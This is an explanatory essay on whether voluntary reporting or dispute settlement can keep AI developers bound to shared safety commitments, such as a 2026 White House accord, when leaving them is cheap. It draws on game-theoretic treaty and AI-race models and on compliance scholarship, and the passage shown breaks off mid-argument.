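# Can voluntary reporting or settlement hold parties to shared AI commitments when exit is cheap?

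## The commitments in question and what makes leaving them cheap

Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, have made joint promises about how they test their models, what they disclose and who checks their work. Governments brokered most of these promises and have made some of their own. Courts or regulators can enforce few of them, so a developer can usually drop an inconvenient promise without losing much. Two often-proposed remedies are for the parties to report regularly on what they do, or to agree on a procedure for settling accusations of broken promises. Economists and treaty scholars have argued for decades about whether either remedy can hold parties to a bargain they are free to leave.

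### The White House Accord

The most prominent current case is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document dated 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term President Donald Trump has told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump signed the accord with six executives: Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Later official lists name SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX (Asianet Newsable, *Mag 7 Voices*).

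The Accord has four layers of control, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording. The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into technical systems. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls. The top layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports from the teams and the auditors.

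The companies arguably promised all this slightly more firmly than Connor Martin suggests in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US committee that screens foreign investment, points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers, and he considers both words unfalsifiable. He finds the word "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly about standards. Near the end, however, the signatories also describe their companies as committed to implementing the controls and audits. A company that never hired an auditor would therefore have broken its word, but one that hired a lenient auditor probably would not have, because the text sets no standard for the auditor's qualifications, independence or methods.

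A company that did break its word would not face any consequences, either. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the document contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and does not require any company to publish its audits. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies and the president left open turning the steps into law "over time".

Staying out was even easier than leaving. Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*, reported on the guest list for the White House lunch where the executives agreed the text. Only six of the companies on that list signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir attended but did not sign. The signatories also helped shape their own terms. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted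 the Trump AI accord*, draws on earlier reporting by Semafor and Politico to recount that Zuckerberg circulated the draft before the lunch and Huang gathered support for it.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a softer commitment on the last item, saying in the White House statement quoted by Reuters that they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing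 their work.

Until the dates were set in December, nobody could have said when a company without an auditor was in breach. From 1 January, anyone can ask each of the six companies which auditor it has hired. But only the roadmap has to be announced, so for everything else outsiders depend on what the companies choose to tell them.

A signatory that left would lose some goodwill in Washington, some credit with customers and its seat at the standards meetings. Staying has its own legal risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the standards meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company that left would still be subject to state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could still pursue it for deceptive public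 statements. Because both apply regardless of membership, neither gives a company a reason to stay.

### Reporting and settlement

In a reporting regime, parties regularly disclose agreed facts about their conduct, such as how much computing power they used or which safety tests they ran. Companies accepted a regime of this kind in the White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments*, where they promised the Biden administration that they would publish a report on every significant new model within the document's scope, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The 2026 Accord provides for less disclosure. Its auditors report to the company's own board, and neither the other signatories nor the public have a right to see the results.

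Outsiders also need to know the terms before they can judge a report. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the US government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August 2026 to clear up confusion over the rules for frontier models, but kept the rulebook private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has departed from it.

Two engineers could read the same complete and honest report of test results and still disagree about whether a company had kept its commitments. Major developers have each published a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In these frameworks, they promise to pause deployment if they lack sufficient safeguards. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Opportunities and Risks* points out that there is no shared understanding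 of which safeguards would be sufficient or who decides.

Settlement is meant to close that gap. It is a procedure or bargain that turns an alleged breach into a fixed obligation to pay, correct or perform. The word covers three rather different arrangements:

- In a private judgment, the parties choose a judge who has no power of compulsion, and the loser pays voluntarily. Suppose the six signatories appointed a panel, the panel found that one of them had skipped an agreed test, and it ordered that company to run the test and pay $10 million. The company would pay only if its standing among the others was worth more than that.
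- In a negotiated end to a legal claim, a defendant pays or changes its conduct so that a plaintiff or regulator will drop a case. Anthropic's agreement in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to end a copyright suit by book authors was of this kind. A court that could have imposed a worse result stood behind the bargain.
- In a standing dispute procedure between states, governments agree in advance on who will hear complaints and what may follow. At the World Trade Organization, a country that wins its case can obtain permission to raise tariffs against a loser that does not change its policy, but no one can force the loser to change it.

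The Accord has no procedure of any of these kinds. The United States and China agreed during Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but neither government has announced such a procedure. Officials can use the channel to ask each other what happened, but ruling on who was at fault would require something more.

### Ways out, and what staying in means

A party exits a commitment whenever it stops being held to it, and formal withdrawal is only the most visible way to do so. Both governments and companies exit. Sanger (2026) recalls in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that Biden followed the 2023 promises with an executive order on AI, which Trump overrode after taking office. Ending the order took only one signature, though it was an instruction rather than a pledge.

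A company can also stay and rewrite the terms. In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Dilution occurs when a party weakens its promise while nominally remaining committed to it.

The 2023 commitments also allow two exits that require no rewriting. First, a company could argue that its promises have already expired. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but did not specify whose regulations would count, and several US states have since passed laws on transparency and incident reporting. Second, a company can release models that the commitments don't cover. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than the company's current best, so a developer need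 not report on a cheaper, faster model that is no more powerful, however many people use it.

Finally, a party can choose not to join. Microsoft and Amazon both made the 2023 promises but did not sign the 2026 Accord, and neither had to withdraw from anything.

These exits make it necessary to distinguish three measures. Participation is whether a party joins and stays. Compliance is whether a participating party does what the commitment says. Depth is how far the commitment requires a party to act differently than it would have anyway. Microsoft is not in breach of the Accord, because it does not participate. Perfect compliance among the six might mean very little if the Accord is shallow, and there is some reason to think it is. By Sanger's account, many of the executives at the lunch were already taking the steps in the text. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported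 that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. The Accord cannot have caused that decision, but a count of compliant companies would still include OpenAI.

The external audit may go deeper, at least for a company that has never let outsiders examine its controls, though the text doesn't make clear how deep. Sanger describes a promise to embed outside experts in development and give them the power to blow the whistle, but the signed wording provides only for a partnership with an auditor or evaluator.

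### Two developers and a promise

A company may drop a promise that it sincerely thinks everyone should keep, usually because it isn't confident enough that others will keep it. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) makes this argument about the two governments, saying that restraint is rational for either side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Game theorists study this situation as the prisoner's dilemma, and a small example with invented numbers is enough to show how it works.

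Suppose developers A and B have each promised three months of safety testing before every release. The table gives each developer's profit from one generation of models, with A's profit first.

| | B keeps the promise | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A drops it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the promise, A earns 5 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 1 by dropping it too and 0 by keeping it. So A does better by dropping the promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had kept it.

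This changes if the developers expect to meet again with each new generation. Let δ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 for how much a developer values the next round relative to this one. A profit of 3 in every round is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Suppose also that each developer keeps the promise until the other drops it, and after that never keeps it again. A developer that drops the promise now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Keeping the promise pays if

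3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 15 and dropping it 9. At δ = 0.3, the figures are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the developer drops it. δ reflects a developer's patience, but it also falls when the developer doubts that there will be a next round on similar terms. Trump said on the day of the signing that the race with China would have a winner, a loser and no "second place". An executive who believed the same about the race between companies would put δ close to zero.

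The calculation assumes that B notices at once. If A can cheat for two rounds before B finds out, A collects 5 twice, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/2, so δ must be at least about 0.71. Reporting can help by shortening the delay, provided the reports are true.

It also assumes that a developer which drops the promise then earns 1. But the developer may do better than that, by finding customers who do not care about the promise or by benefiting from other companies' restraint without restraining itself. If w is this outside option, the amount a party can earn per round after leaving, the condition becomes δ ≥ 2/(5 − w). With w at 2 the developer needs a δ of at least 0.67, and with w at 2.5 it needs 0.8. Once w reaches 3, no δ below 1 is enough. The exit cost, which is what a party loses by leaving, is 3 − w in each later round, and exit is cheap when this is small. Better reporting does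 not help much in that case, since a developer that loses little or nothing by leaving has little reason to care whether the others see it leave.

### Three answers, and the promises they concern

Some economists, including Scott Barrett in his work on environmental treaties, hold that easy exit defeats commitments. They argue that an agreement must be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to join and comply without outside enforcement, and that such agreements tend either to have few members or to require little of them. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that reporting and review are mostly enough, because states generally mean to keep their promises and fall short when rules are unclear or they lack capacity. The economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast fall between these views. In their model of medieval trade fairs,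 the judge has no power to collect debts, but his rulings combined with public records can keep traders honest as long as access to the fair is worth more to them than the debt.

The table lists the main AI commitments to which these answers would have to apply. One began as a government request. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes a June 2026 executive order in which Trump asked developers for early access to certain frontier models for a cybersecurity review.

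| Commitment | Who made it | What it asks | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary AI Commitments, 2023 | Fifteen companies, with the Biden White House | Internal and external testing, sharing of risk information, public reports on significant new models | No penalty; the promises end once regulation on the same issues arrives |
| Safety frameworks, from 2023 | Individual frontier developers | Tests for dangerous capabilities; a pause in deployment if safeguards are insufficient | Criticism; each developer can rewrite its own document |
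| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, with the British and South Korean governments | A published safety framework; no development or deployment if severe risks stay above the company's own limits | No penalty; criticism |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Developers that choose to sign | Documentation, a copyright policy and, for the most capable models, management of severe risks | An easier way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act; the legal duties remain |
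| Early access under the June 2026 order | Developers that agree to the US government's request | Access for the government up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Goodwill in Washington |
| White House Accord, September 2026, with dates added in December | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | No penalty; goodwill and a seat at the standards meetings |

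## The case that cheap exit defeats voluntary commitments

Most proposals for better reporting or settlement target members that cheat. The economists who think cheap exit defeats commitments worry more about parties that never join, or that leave once the terms become burdensome. An outsider has broken no rule, so no judge can rule against it, yet it benefits from what members do to make AI safer. On this view, free riding would limit what a voluntary agreement could achieve even if no member cheated.

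### Barrett's participation model

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, argued that when many countries share a resource, treaties can do little to improve on what those countries would do anyway. Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997) gives a version of the argument that requires only arithmetic.

Each of N parties decides whether to cooperate, which for AI developers might mean testing every model for three months before release. If z parties cooperate, then

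- a party that does not cooperate earns bz, and
- a party that cooperates earns −c + dz.

The cost of cooperating is c, b is what each cooperator's effort is worth to an outsider, and d is what it is worth to a cooperator. Barrett assumes that c is larger than d, so a party that cooperates alone loses. He also assumes that each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although their combined payoff is highest when all cooperate. This is an N-player prisoner's dilemma.

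Suppose k of the parties sign an agreement. Barrett assumes that members always keep their word, because he wants to know whether good compliance would be enough. He also assumes that they choose the terms that are best for them as a group. Outsiders will not cooperate, so each member's payoff is −c + dk if the members cooperate and 0 if they don't. Members are therefore better off cooperating only if k > c/d.

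The stable number of members is therefore the smallest integer above c/d. At that size, if one member leaves, too few remain for cooperation to be worthwhile, so the rest stop cooperating and the leaver gets nothing. In any larger agreement, the others keep cooperating after a member leaves. The leaver is then better off, because it still benefits from their efforts without contributing.

In one of Barrett's examples, b = d = 3, c = 4 and there are five parties. Since c/d is about 1.33, the stable number is two.

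| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member that left would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 12 |

With two members, each member earns −4 + 3 × 2 = 2. If one left, the other would stop cooperating, because cooperating alone would earn it −4 + 3 = −1, and the leaver's profit would fall from 2 to 0. An outsider's profit would fall from 6 to 5 if it joined. No party gains by joining or leaving, and the five together earn 22. They would earn 55 if all of them cooperated, but then each could raise its own profit from 11 to 12 by leaving.

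Outsiders do better than members, so every party would rather stay out. If the parties decide one after another, the first three refuse and the last two have to join.

Large agreements can hold when little is at stake. With b = d = 1 and c = 149, the stable number is 150, so in a world of 150 countries all of them cooperate. Each gives up 149 to receive 150, for a gain of 1. If one left, the remaining 149 would gain nothing by continuing, so the agreement would collapse and the leaver would lose its gain of 1. By contrast, if the 150 countries faced the payoffs of the five-party example, each would gain 446 from full cooperation, but only two would join. When the burden of cooperating is small relative to the benefits, a few members are enough to make it worthwhile, so a country can leave a larger agreement without causing it to collapse. Barrett concludes that voluntary agreements achieve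 the least when the parties have the greatest need for them.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the parties are identical and that members cannot keep the benefits of cooperation from outsiders. Real agreements can sometimes penalise outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals does by restricting trade with them. Barrett also warns against applying the theory carelessly to companies. Firms can enforce a contract in court if their cooperation is lawful, but they cannot negotiate openly if it is not. The White House Accord has no penalties and its signatories' lawyers worry about antitrust, so the signatories cannot rely on the courts or bargain as freely as governments do.

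### Cheating, and threats that nobody would carry out

In Barrett's model, an agreement that deters members from leaving needs no additional penalty to deter cheating. The worst a cheating member can do to the others is behave as it would if it had left, so any threat strong enough to prevent exit is also strong enough to prevent cheating.

This holds only because everyone in the model can see what everyone else does. Resigning from an agreement is public, but a developer that skips a promised test may hide this for months and keep the benefits of membership. Reporting can make such cheating as visible as resigning, but it cannot make resigning less attractive.

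A standard, more hopeful argument in game theory is that any number of parties can sustain cooperation if they interact repeatedly, are patient enough, and each threaten never to cooperate again after a single breach. The two developers in the earlier example relied on that threat. Barrett objects that parties who can talk to each other would not carry it out, because after a breach they would all be better off agreeing to cooperate again.

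Suppose one of the five parties has cheated and offers to make amends by cooperating for a round while the other four hold back. Each of the four would earn 3 in that round, but 11 if all five resumed cooperation at once. They would rather forgive, and a party tempted to cheat knows this beforehand. With only two parties, the threat of punishment is believable because the punisher earns 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving.

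In general, the punishers will carry out the punishment only if b ≥ −c + dN, so N can be at most (b + c)/d. In the example this limit is 7/3, which means at most two parties can sustain full cooperation, as in the version without repetition. Barrett also shows that excusing some parties from punishing does not help.

The Accord has the same problem. If one company failed to hire an auditor, the other five could dismiss theirs, but this would mostly harm themselves and anyone who relies on their models. The Accord does not provide for a milder or more targeted response.

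### Why high compliance may mean little

Chayes and Chayes point out that states mostly keep their treaties although penalties are rare. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept this but dispute what it implies. States choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance may therefore show only that states promised what they were going to do anyway.

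Downs and colleagues compare this to a school-board member trying to find out whether orchestras need rehearsals. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent and a rival district has not. She attends fifteen concerts in each, counts about the same number of mistakes and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. To judge the effect of the cuts from the mistakes, she would have to account for the difficulty of the music, which corresponds to a treaty's depth.

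A model of two countries setting tariffs shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Without a treaty, each country charges a 100 percent tariff, and both are patient, with a discount factor of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side threatens two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. The deepest cut the countries can sustain, even with retaliation that never ends, is 37.19 percent.

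The arms control record fits this fairly well:

- The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, at a time when the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those under construction.
- The follow-up treaty, SALT II, reduced launchers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.
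- The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s asked for much more, and its members broke it more often. Two American aircraft carriers came in at nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

The United States missed most of Japan's naval violations, and domestic politics kept it from acting on those it knew about. Downs and colleagues infer that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. This is a problem for any reporting regime whose members do not intend to react to violations.

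Governments deepened their trade commitments and strengthened enforcement at the same time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either side in a dispute could block a ruling. When governments agreed on much larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where rulings take effect unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues believe the cuts would have been impossible without the tougher procedure. The timing supports their view, but governments might have wanted both because they had become keener on free trade.

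Their evidence is limited because they picked prominent cases to counter a sweeping claim, and nobody can observe what a country would have done without a treaty. They admit that the later START treaty, which cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, looks deep and had little enforcement. They discount it because the Soviet Union, which had built those warheads, no longer existed. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

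Barrett thinks Downs and colleagues are probably right about the shallowness of agreements but may be wrong about its cause. If free riding is the main obstacle, stricter enforcement against members will not deepen an agreement and may persuade some of them to leave. Downs and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, admitting only parties that can meet demanding commitments. The group would be smaller and its agreement deeper, but they do not claim to know whether this trade-off between size and depth is unavoidable.

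The AI commitments give developers plenty of freedom to choose terms that are easy to meet. Under the Seoul commitments, for instance, each company sets its own limits on severe risks. A perfect record of respecting those limits would be hard to interpret without knowing what they were and whether the company had changed them when a model came close to exceeding them.

### Races between AI developers

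Models of AI races help explain why a developer might leave an agreement that it thinks wise. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with probability equal to its chosen s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, and a disaster at 0.

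Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and it values winning se more than a rival's win, where e is the enmity between teams. If the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, that is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams, but only to 60 percent for five.

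If two teams with µ and e equal to 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. A regime in which developers report their computing power but not their precautions might therefore do harm.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues. In its model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can respond to each other over time, while Armstrong and colleagues' teams make a single choice. Which result applies depends on whether developers can still change course after reading each other's reports.

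A larger prize increases what a developer gains by breaking its promise. In the earlier two-developer example, a developer that did so earned 5 in that round. If it earns T instead, keeping the promise requires a discount factor δ of at least (T − 3)/(T − 1), which rises from 0.5 at T = 5 to 0.9 at T = 21.

A shorter race makes defection more tempting. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a prize B that two careful developers share after W rounds, so each earns B/(2W) per round. With a prize of 100, each earns 0.5 per round in a 100-round race and 5 per round in a 10-round race. A shorter race also leaves fewer rounds in which anyone could punish a defector, so δ falls as the temptation grows.

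*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies such a race. Three labs decide how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. Each lab devotes 50 percent of its computing power to the race when the prize makes up half of the industry's value. That share falls to about 8 percent when the prize makes up a quarter of the value, and rises to 95 percent, the model's maximum, when it makes up three quarters.

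A promise to go slower would not hold in this model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. If one lab kept to the pace best for all three, its rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, while a rule binding all three would cut it to 6 percent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies spend more on safety, although labs in the model respond by racing faster.

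The 75 percent comes from a scenario, not an estimate. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, a binding rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

There is less laboratory evidence on racing, but it suggests that parties who are behind are more likely to break away. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals without comparable safeguards covers a situation of this kind, and Anthropic changed its own policy in 2026.

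The danger of a race can also lead firms to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely the further capabilities get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium between tied firms. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or hold back, and if the danger is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Patience and faster progress on safety both favour holding back. In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm is more willing to stop if its rival can see it stop and trusts it to be rational.

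In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for governments. They argue that a state prefers a mutual pause to a race once it thinks losing control of a superintelligent system would be bad enough compared with the advantage of winning, and that it would pause alone if it feared this even more. They accept that the room for a pause currently looks limited, and that two states that both want one may still race because neither trusts the other.

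These hopeful results are consistent with Barrett's model, because they concern parties that would rather hold back than race, at least if their rivals hold back too. His model excludes such parties by assuming that each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. The United States may have been such a party when it joined the Montreal Protocol. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, cites a 1988 US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion in benefits for $21 billion in costs if it alone carried out the treaty's terms.

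The disagreement about AI is therefore largely over how much danger a developer thinks its own speed adds. A developer that expects its rivals to cause the same catastrophe anyway has little to gain by slowing down. Neither reporting nor settlement would change that belief directly, though credible reports that its rivals had slowed down might.

### Small groups and different costs

Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, and even that may be too many for cooperation to hold. In Barrett's model, two parties can always cooperate, but in some cases no larger group can. In Gan's model, labs use 11 percent of their computing power for the race when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three and 95 percent when there are four.

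The number of parties can also grow during an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a treaty between the NATO countries and China that caps the computing power used for training, and suggests that members would likely withdraw if an outsider were about to catch up. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months to construct and members need time to stay ahead. Such a clause may persuade governments to join, but it also makes exit easy by design.

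Even between two parties, a voluntary pause may hold only for a limited time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies a pause between a leading country and a follower, each of which can monitor the other at a cost. The pause lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter a secret restart costs less than either country gains from cooperating. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, the later a secret restart begins, the faster it would reach the frontier and the less time the other side would have to respond. In the main example, the pause is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the start.

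A real agreement among four parties did much better than this. Fur seals in the North Pacific breed on American and Russian territory but spend much of their time on the high seas, where Canadian and Japanese hunters had nearly wiped them out by the early twentieth century. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, signed the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty. FAO picks out four features that made it work:

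- It banned hunting at sea, which left the harvest to the two countries with breeding grounds, and they had good reason to look after their herds.
- Those two countries paid the others in skins. The 1957 version of the treaty set the payment at 15 percent of the annual harvest.
- Officials of any member could board another member's ship and seize it if they had reasonable cause to suspect hunting at sea.
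- After a violation that the members could not settle, any of them could give notice and end the whole treaty nine months later.

The threat to end the treaty was believable because there were few members to persuade and all of them stood to lose from a return to open hunting. FAO contrasts this treaty with a plant protection convention that had 81 signatories but requirements so weak that they gave countries little reason to join.

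AI developers are similar in number to the sealing countries but so far have little else in common with them. A skipped safety test leaves no physical evidence like the dead seals that inspectors could find on a ship. More importantly, Canada and Japan received a share of what their restraint saved, while no AI commitment pays a company for holding back. Governments could in principle bargain this way, however. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a country with an 80 percent chance of winning a race might still join a treaty if it feared disaster enough, and that its rival could offer concessions if the country hesitated.

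Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, show that the theory's usual finding of two or three members depends on how costs change as a country cuts more pollution. If each further cut costs more than the last, and the increases do not shrink, a stable agreement can have no more than three members when benefits rise in proportion to the total cut. If the cost of further cuts levels off at some point, a stable agreement can be any size.

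The main example concerns countries that burn coal and could switch to gas or solar power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gas removes half a unit of a country's pollution at a cost of 0.6, solar removes the full unit at a cost of 3.15, and each unit removed anywhere is worth 1 to every country. Six members would choose solar, and each would earn 6 − 3.15 = 2.85. If one left, the remaining five would do slightly better with gas and would remove only 2.5 units in total. The country that left would then earn 2.5, less than the 2.85 it earns as a member, so it stays. Without the gas option, a stable agreement would have four members.

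Members are deterred from leaving here because the others would respond by doing less. The others don't need to make a threat, since doing less would be in their own interest. But Karp and Simon acknowledge that this result is fragile. If solar costs 3.55, a member earns 2.45 by staying and 2.5 by leaving, and the only stable agreement left is one in which two countries use gas. That smaller agreement is also stable at the lower price, so countries could remain in it even when the larger one is possible.

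The same effect would benefit AI developers only if one company's exit led the others to switch to cheaper precautions, perhaps from outside audits to internal tests, and this left the departing company worse off. A company that cares mainly about the commercial race would probably welcome less testing by its rivals only if it didn't also speed them up. If it did, the company would lose some of its lead.

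## The case that reporting and review keep most parties in line

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally keep their treaties unless something gets in the way. The economists who distrust easy exit assume instead that a party keeps asking whether keeping its promise is still in its interest. Chayes and Chayes don't claim to have proved their assumption, and they doubt that anyone could. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate. They prefer their assumption because it is more useful to people trying to improve compliance. Someone who expects constant calculation will look to sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and rarely used, and may overlook the ordinary diplomacy on which treaties mostly depend.

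They also give three reasons to find the assumption plausible. Officials lack the time to reconsider every commitment, so they follow existing rules by default, and a colleague who wants to break a rule has to argue for doing so. Governments spend years negotiating treaties and shape them to suit their interests. Officials also feel an obligation to obey the law. The last reason is weaker for AI pledges, most of which are not law, but the first may apply to companies too. Once a developer has a safety team and a testing routine, a manager in a hurry has to argue for skipping the tests.

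### Why parties fall short

Chayes and Chayes accept that states sometimes break treaties on purpose, but they think most apparent breaches have more innocent causes.

One is ambiguity. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop a space-based missile defence, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned tests of "components" of such a system. A Pentagon legal unit checked each proposed test against detailed internal rules and concluded that they complied. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. The 2023 AI commitments had a similar problem. Companies promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, but the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that the wording was very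 vague. Even a reward scheme that excluded many problems with the models themselves arguably complied.

Some parties also lack the means to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their annual consumption of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help. Frontier developers have plenty of money, but they may lack reliable tests for the dangers they have promised to look for.

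Finally, some promises take years to carry out, so a party can look worse at any one moment than it is. Governments often allow for this by starting with light duties and adding to them. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation on research and policy. In 1987, the Montreal Protocol called for halving CFC consumption by 2000, and in 1990 governments agreed to end it entirely by the same deadline.

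Chayes and Chayes therefore judge a treaty by whether breaches stay within what the other parties can tolerate, rather than by whether every party obeys every rule. They compare it to an American highway where the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police seem comfortable with that.

These causes do not explain every breach. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution had clear language that its members did not dispute, and it gave them enough time to comply. Members with greater political capacity did not comply better than others.

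### From reporting to pressure

The remedy Chayes and Chayes propose is a process that gradually leaves a party with fewer excuses. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Parties report what they have done. They often do this badly when the reports are not central to the bargain. The Montreal Protocol could not work without consumption figures, so its members and secretariat pressed hard for the missing ones, with some success.
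2. Other parties check the reports, which is easier if the rule concerns something visible. From 1954 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, with modest results, because it was difficult to monitor what a captain released. In 1978 they required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks instead. Shipping authorities could easily inspect these, and compliance came close to 100 percent.
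3. A party whose conduct looks doubtful has to explain itself. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. It maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space.
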